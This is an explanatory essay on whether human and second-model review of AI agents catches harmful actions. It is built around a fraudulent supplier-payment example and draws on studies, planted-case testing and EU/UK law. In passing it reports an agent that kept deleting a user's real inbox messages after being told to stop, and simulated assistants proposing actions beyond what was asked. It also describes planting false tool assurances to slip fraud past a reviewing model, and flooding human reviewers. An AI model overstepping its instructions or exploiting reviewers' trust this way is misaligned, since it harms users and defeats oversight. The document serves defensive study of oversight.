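A language model can read every document for every payment without getting bored, but it may rely on another system's reassurance, as people do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether 11 model configurations could identify security flaws in pieces of computer code. The code came with notes presented as the output of an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a necessary safety check was present, and others that one was missing. The models could have refuted either kind of note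 by reading the code.

False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models usually looked for and found a check that a note described as missing, but they often repeated the claim that a check was present without looking for it.

During the audit, the model deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually identify a false assurance when asked to verify it, but during the audit it often didn't check. An attacker who wants to get the Northgate payment past a second model therefore has good reason to plant the words "bank details verified".

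Rewording the instructions did not help reliably. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and the smaller gain could be chance. A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked every claim against the code, then made its decision with the refuted claims listed. This raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

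Most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the strongest current models may accept an agent's claims less readily. Still, a company that uses a model as second reviewer should give it the original invoice and supplier record, and have it test the agent's claims one by one before it gives an opinion.

### An opposing advocate

A second model could also argue against the first. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge answers to questions about a text they had not read. In one version, a single adviser who had read the text argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers in both versions could reveal short quotations from the text. Judges were right 74% of the time with one adviser and 84% with two.

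An opposing adviser can supply a sentence that a single adviser would leave out, such as the clause requiring Northgate's contract changes to be confirmed by telephone. But the advisers may need to respond to each other for this to help. In an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022), readers saw one written argument for each side, and the arguments did not make their answers more accurate.

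Both experiments also gave the advisers the full text, and one side always had the right answer. Two agents that have read only the forged email could debate without either finding out who owns the bank account. An opponent that had to argue against all 1,000 payments would produce hundreds of weak objections a day, and the clerk would soon stop reading them. Debate makes more sense for a few large or disputed payments.

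### Fewer decisions, with more attention for each

If fixed rules could settle 950 of the company's 1,000 payments, one person could review the other 50 in about four hours, at five minutes each. The difficulty is finding rules that settle the right cases.

People who write their own permission rules may avoid deciding anything in them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on actions that an AI model had not already allowed. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money,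 sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants who set their own rules blocked the fewest excess actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that decided every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model-filter group did not. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, they approved 133 at a prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

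Yan can't say why the rules group approved so much. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but the study didn't test that. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might be happy to get a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. Late in the study, Yan assigned new participants only to the rules group, but the result was similar among those recruited before then.

The few firm rules ("allow" or "never") blocked 31 of the 46 excess actions they covered (67%), while people blocked 33% of the excess actions that came back as prompts. Participants chose which categories to settle, so this isn't a fair comparison. But for private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every excess action without stopping anything the task required, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. "Never" rules in the other categories blocked 11 actions that the task required, because those categories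 mixed wanted and unwanted actions.

Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient or the amount. For example, software could automatically make a payment if it matches a purchase order, goes to an account the supplier has used for a year, and stays within a daily limit. It could refuse any payment to a new account until an employee has recorded a call to the supplier, and the prompt would have no button to override this. Software can also sort less predictable cases, as auto mode did when it blocked a far larger number of dangerous commands than the testers refused.

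Software outside the agent has to enforce these rules. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Enforcement can also fail if it depends on a model's judgement. In Yan's tests, a language model that sorted an agent's tools into categories let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

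For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That could work for moving a file to another folder, where missing the countdown does little harm. A bank transfer may be impossible to recall, so it should go through only if the user confirms it.

A clerk who can't settle a case also needs someone to pass it to, and the payment should stay on hold in the meantime. Otherwise the clerk may approve it for lack of other options. The company also has to plan for busy days. One reviewer with six hours can give 72 payments five minutes each. An attacker who sent 200 false account changes in one morning would cut that to less than two minutes each, unless the payments the reviewer can't reach wait until the next day.

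## How can an organisation test whether its human review works?

Suppose the company has redesigned its approval screen, given clerks more time and written rules for new bank accounts. To learn whether the clerks now stop bad payments, it has to see what they do when one arrives. The figures that most companies already collect don't show this. Imagine three clerks who each review 1,000 payments and refuse 30:

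| | Harmful payments received | Harmful payments refused | Harmless payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Reads nothing, refuses 3% at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 |
| Reads everything, worries too much | 0 | – | 30 |

All three approve 97%, the same share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users approve.

Override rates have a similar weakness, though a rate of zero can be informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That is true over long periods. If the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, a clerk who overrides nothing in 1,000 payments has almost certainly let errors through. But a batch of 50 payments has a 61% chance of containing no errors. A clerk can also match the agent's error rate while overriding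 the wrong payments.

A signed record shows only that someone with the clerk's login pressed a button. Cigna's doctors signed their denials too.

Counting the errors that clerks catch can make worse review look like a better agent, because an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect, as Naito notes. If V is the number of outputs, p the chance that one is wrong and d the chance that review detects the error, the institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). Suppose 1% of 10,000 payments are wrong and the clerks' detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. They now report 40 errors instead of 80, so the agent seems to have improved, but the number of errors they miss has risen from 20 to 60.

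*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people found each defect during review, after review, or once the output was in use. These records would reveal some of the problems that reviewers missed, such as the payment that the real Northgate calls about, but not the frauds that nobody discovers.

### Test images at airports

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the projected items.

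Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these test images, which 728 screeners at one airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the test images also did better in the covert tests, so the images measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower detection rate than for the test images, so a screener's score on test images is probably higher than the share of real threats they would find.

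Unrealistic test images may explain some of the gap. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged roughly a third of an airport's test images to be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the whole method.

People who review AI systems seldom face such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, in the work of their internal agents and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested the monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The experiment with 1,053 testers came close, though it used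 hired testers instead of a company's own reviewers.

In one medical test, researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

### Planting a false invoice

A test for the Northgate clerk could start with a forged email and an invoice that lists a new bank account. The supplier should be real and the amount ordinary. Some cases should omit information instead of stating something false. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for AI systems to find. Seven were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

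Each harmful test case needs a similar harmless one, such as a supplier that really has changed banks and confirmed it by telephone. Otherwise, a clerk who refuses every new account will get a perfect score. The airport study had no usable figures for false alarms, and Litvak didn't measure them, so we can't tell how much their detection rates depended on reviewers flagging more cases overall.

Clerks should know, as airport screeners do, that the company runs tests, but they should not know when. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers who suspect a test behave differently, so even a good test probably overstates how much reviewers catch in everyday work. The test cases should arrive one at a time, and some should come late in a shift or on the busiest day of the month.

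Approving a planted payment must not move any money. The payment software can keep a list of test cases and cancel those transfers after the clerk has decided. Neither the clerk nor the agent should have access to the list. As a second safeguard, the new account on the invoice can belong to the company, so a failed cancellation would only move money between its own accounts. Someone at Northgate needs to know about the test, because a good clerk will phone to ask about the new account.

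The company also has to decide where to insert the test case. A forged email sent to the agent's mailbox tests the agent, the screen and the clerk together, while a false payment placed directly on the screen tests only the clerk, so the results can be very different. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. If software picked those 50 at random, each flagged transcript would have a one in 2,000 chance of being read. Anthropic's filters presumably do much better than random selection, but testing only the readers would not show how much better.

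### Rare targets are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

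*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Rarity had no consistent effect on d′, the measure of how well they could tell targets from everything else. The smaller studies reported larger shifts in willingness, so the average shift may be somewhat too high.

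A training-room test in which half of the invoices are fraudulent could report a catch rate of 84% for a clerk who catches only 50% of frauds at work, where fraud is rare. The clerk may be equally good at telling harmful payments from harmless ones in both settings (a d′ of 2), but refuse 16% of harmless payments in the test and only 2.3% at work. This reluctance to refuse payments at work is partly sensible, because most refusals affect honest suppliers when fraud is rare.

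Combining several people's judgements usually helps, but it can fail when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more judgements reduced misses in nearly every condition. The exception was the condition where only 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of targets, a majority vote misses 65%.

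Planted cases can reduce the prevalence effect as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. They found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When the extra displays contained only one of the letters, students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a company plants only changed bank accounts, its clerks may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting inflated prices.

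Planted cases also make the test easier than normal work because reviewers see fraud more often. If five of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent and the company plants 30 more, its clerks see fraud seven times as often as usual. Planting one case a day would raise the frequency much less, but the company would need a month to collect 30 results.

### How much do 30 successes prove?

If reviewers miss a share m of harmful cases, the chance that they catch all of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ, assuming that the cases are independent. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

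m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 cases the bound is 9.5%, so reviewers who miss almost one harmful payment in ten would still get a perfect score on one test in 20.

| Planted cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If reviewers miss one of 30 test cases, the upper bound on their miss rate rises to about 15%. At a company with 1,000 payments a day, five of them harmful, a 10% miss rate would let through one harmful payment every two days on average.

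A good result for the team can also hide a bad reviewer. If ten clerks get three cases each, one who misses half of all frauds still has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 test images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. That is enough for comparing groups, but experts recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose over the four years as screeners came to find more than 90% of them, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish between screeners. So a company can use a month of planted invoices to measure how its team is doing, but the results would be a poor basis for disciplining a clerk.

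### Finding where the review failed

The chance of stopping a harmful payment is the product of four factors, and a planted case can show which factor failed. Suppose the company sends 40 forged invoices through the agent's mailbox and stops 14 of them.

| What went wrong | Cases lost | Cases left | How the company can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The telling evidence never reached the screen | 12 | 28 | Saved copy of the screen |
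| The clerk did not notice it | 10 | 18 | A question straight after the decision |
| The clerk noticed but approved | 3 | 15 | The clerk's stated reason |
| The clerk refused but the software tried to pay | 1 | 14 | Payment log |

For the last row, the company has to log attempts to pay after a refusal. The software cancels every planted payment, so failures at this stage would otherwise never show up.

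Missing evidence caused the most losses here, but the company would gain more if its clerks always noticed the evidence that does reach their screens. With that change alone, it would stop about 22 of the 40. If instead the evidence always reached the screen, it would stop 20. This comparison would change if an attacker could keep evidence off the screen.

A reviewer can miss an error by never looking at it, or by looking at it without recognising it. Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to separate these two kinds of miss in students searching for targets. Adding planted targets reduced the first kind from 17.8% to 12.5% of displays with a target and had no measurable effect on the second. Few companies will use eye tracking on their clerks, but they can ask, "Which account number was on the invoice?" A log of the files the clerk opened can help check the answer, since some pilots in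 the automation experiments remembered signals that had never appeared.

When people monitor an agent instead of approving each action, the test should also time the response. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

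### What planted cases can't test

Planted cases test only attacks that someone has already thought of. If the company plants 30 forged account changes and its clerks catch them all, the 10% bound applies only to forged changes of that kind. The clerks might still miss every payment in a scheme nobody at the company has imagined. Outside testers who can invent their own attacks can narrow this gap, much as covert tests supplement the projected images at airports. But a real attacker may have more time and know things about the company that the testers don't.

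Whoever designs the test determines much of the result by choosing how difficult the cases are. In the airport's covert tests, screeners' odds of finding an item in the most complex cases were about an eighth of their odds in the simplest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% in the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one set of screeners was much worse. A company could get a flattering score just by planting easy cases, so anyone who relies on the score should ask to see the cases used.

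### What European and British law requires

The EU AI Act requires conditions that make good review possible, but it does not require a particular catch rate. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka found when training students that awareness is a weak protection on its own.

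The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. They "could be from one or more entities" and may include the system's operator, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule doesn't require them to use different evidence, so both could compare the same two look-alike photos and make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, even though a false match there can lead to someone losing their liberty.

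None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

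Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

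In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can't escape Article 22 just by placing a person between the score and the customer. Courts will need more than agreement rates to judge well whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

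Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. People must still be told about a significant automated decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British company whose clerks sign off every file unread may therefore owe people these safeguards. A planted-case test would be good evidence of whether the clerks' involvement is meaningful, but the Act doesn't require one.

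### What security guidance recommends

Besides the five countries' joint guidance on agents, companies can use the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Naito notes that it asks organisations to define and document their oversight processes. But a company could document a process in detail without knowing whether it catches any problems.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends human approval for high-impact actions in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It also recommends limiting what an agent can do and checking permissions in the systems that carry out the action. Its later list for agents includes attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent, which makes the reviewer a possible target. Another OWASP document, on threats to agents, describes attackers who overwhelm reviewers with requests. These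 threats would make good planted cases. A company could send 50 harmless requests followed by a harmful one, or have the agent give a confident but false reason for a payment.

### Does requiring review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. Green examined 41 such policies and found that they assume people can provide the oversight they require, although the evidence suggests that people can't. Agencies can then use the promise of review to justify buying a faulty system. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved its output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

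Green proposes that institutions carry the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The experiments on automation bias support much of Green's argument, but the claim that "people can't do it" is too broad. Reviewers' results vary widely with the evidence, time and authority they have, which is a good reason to test each arrangement rather than assume it works or fails. Green's proposal also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A small agency could run 59 planted cases, but it would struggle to show that its reviewers miss fewer than one harmful decision in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 planted cases without a miss.

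Other scholars reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others that a catch rate doesn't measure, including justifying a decision, taking responsibility for it and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who loses a disability benefit may want an official to hear their side and explain the decision, even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

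An appeal can also correct errors that planted cases would never reveal, because the claimant may know something that isn't in the file. An agency can judge how well its appeals work by how many people use them, how long they take and how often the official changes the outcome. But a low number of appeals could mean either that the decisions are good or that people have given up.

Accountability is an adequate reply to Green only if the reviewer can see the evidence and change the result. An official who can't do both can still be blamed for the decision, which is what Green objects to. The reply is also stronger for decisions such as stopping someone's benefits, where dignity matters a great deal. Dignity is hardly at stake in the Northgate payment. The company wants its clerk to stop fraud, and a catch rate is the right way to measure whether the clerk does.
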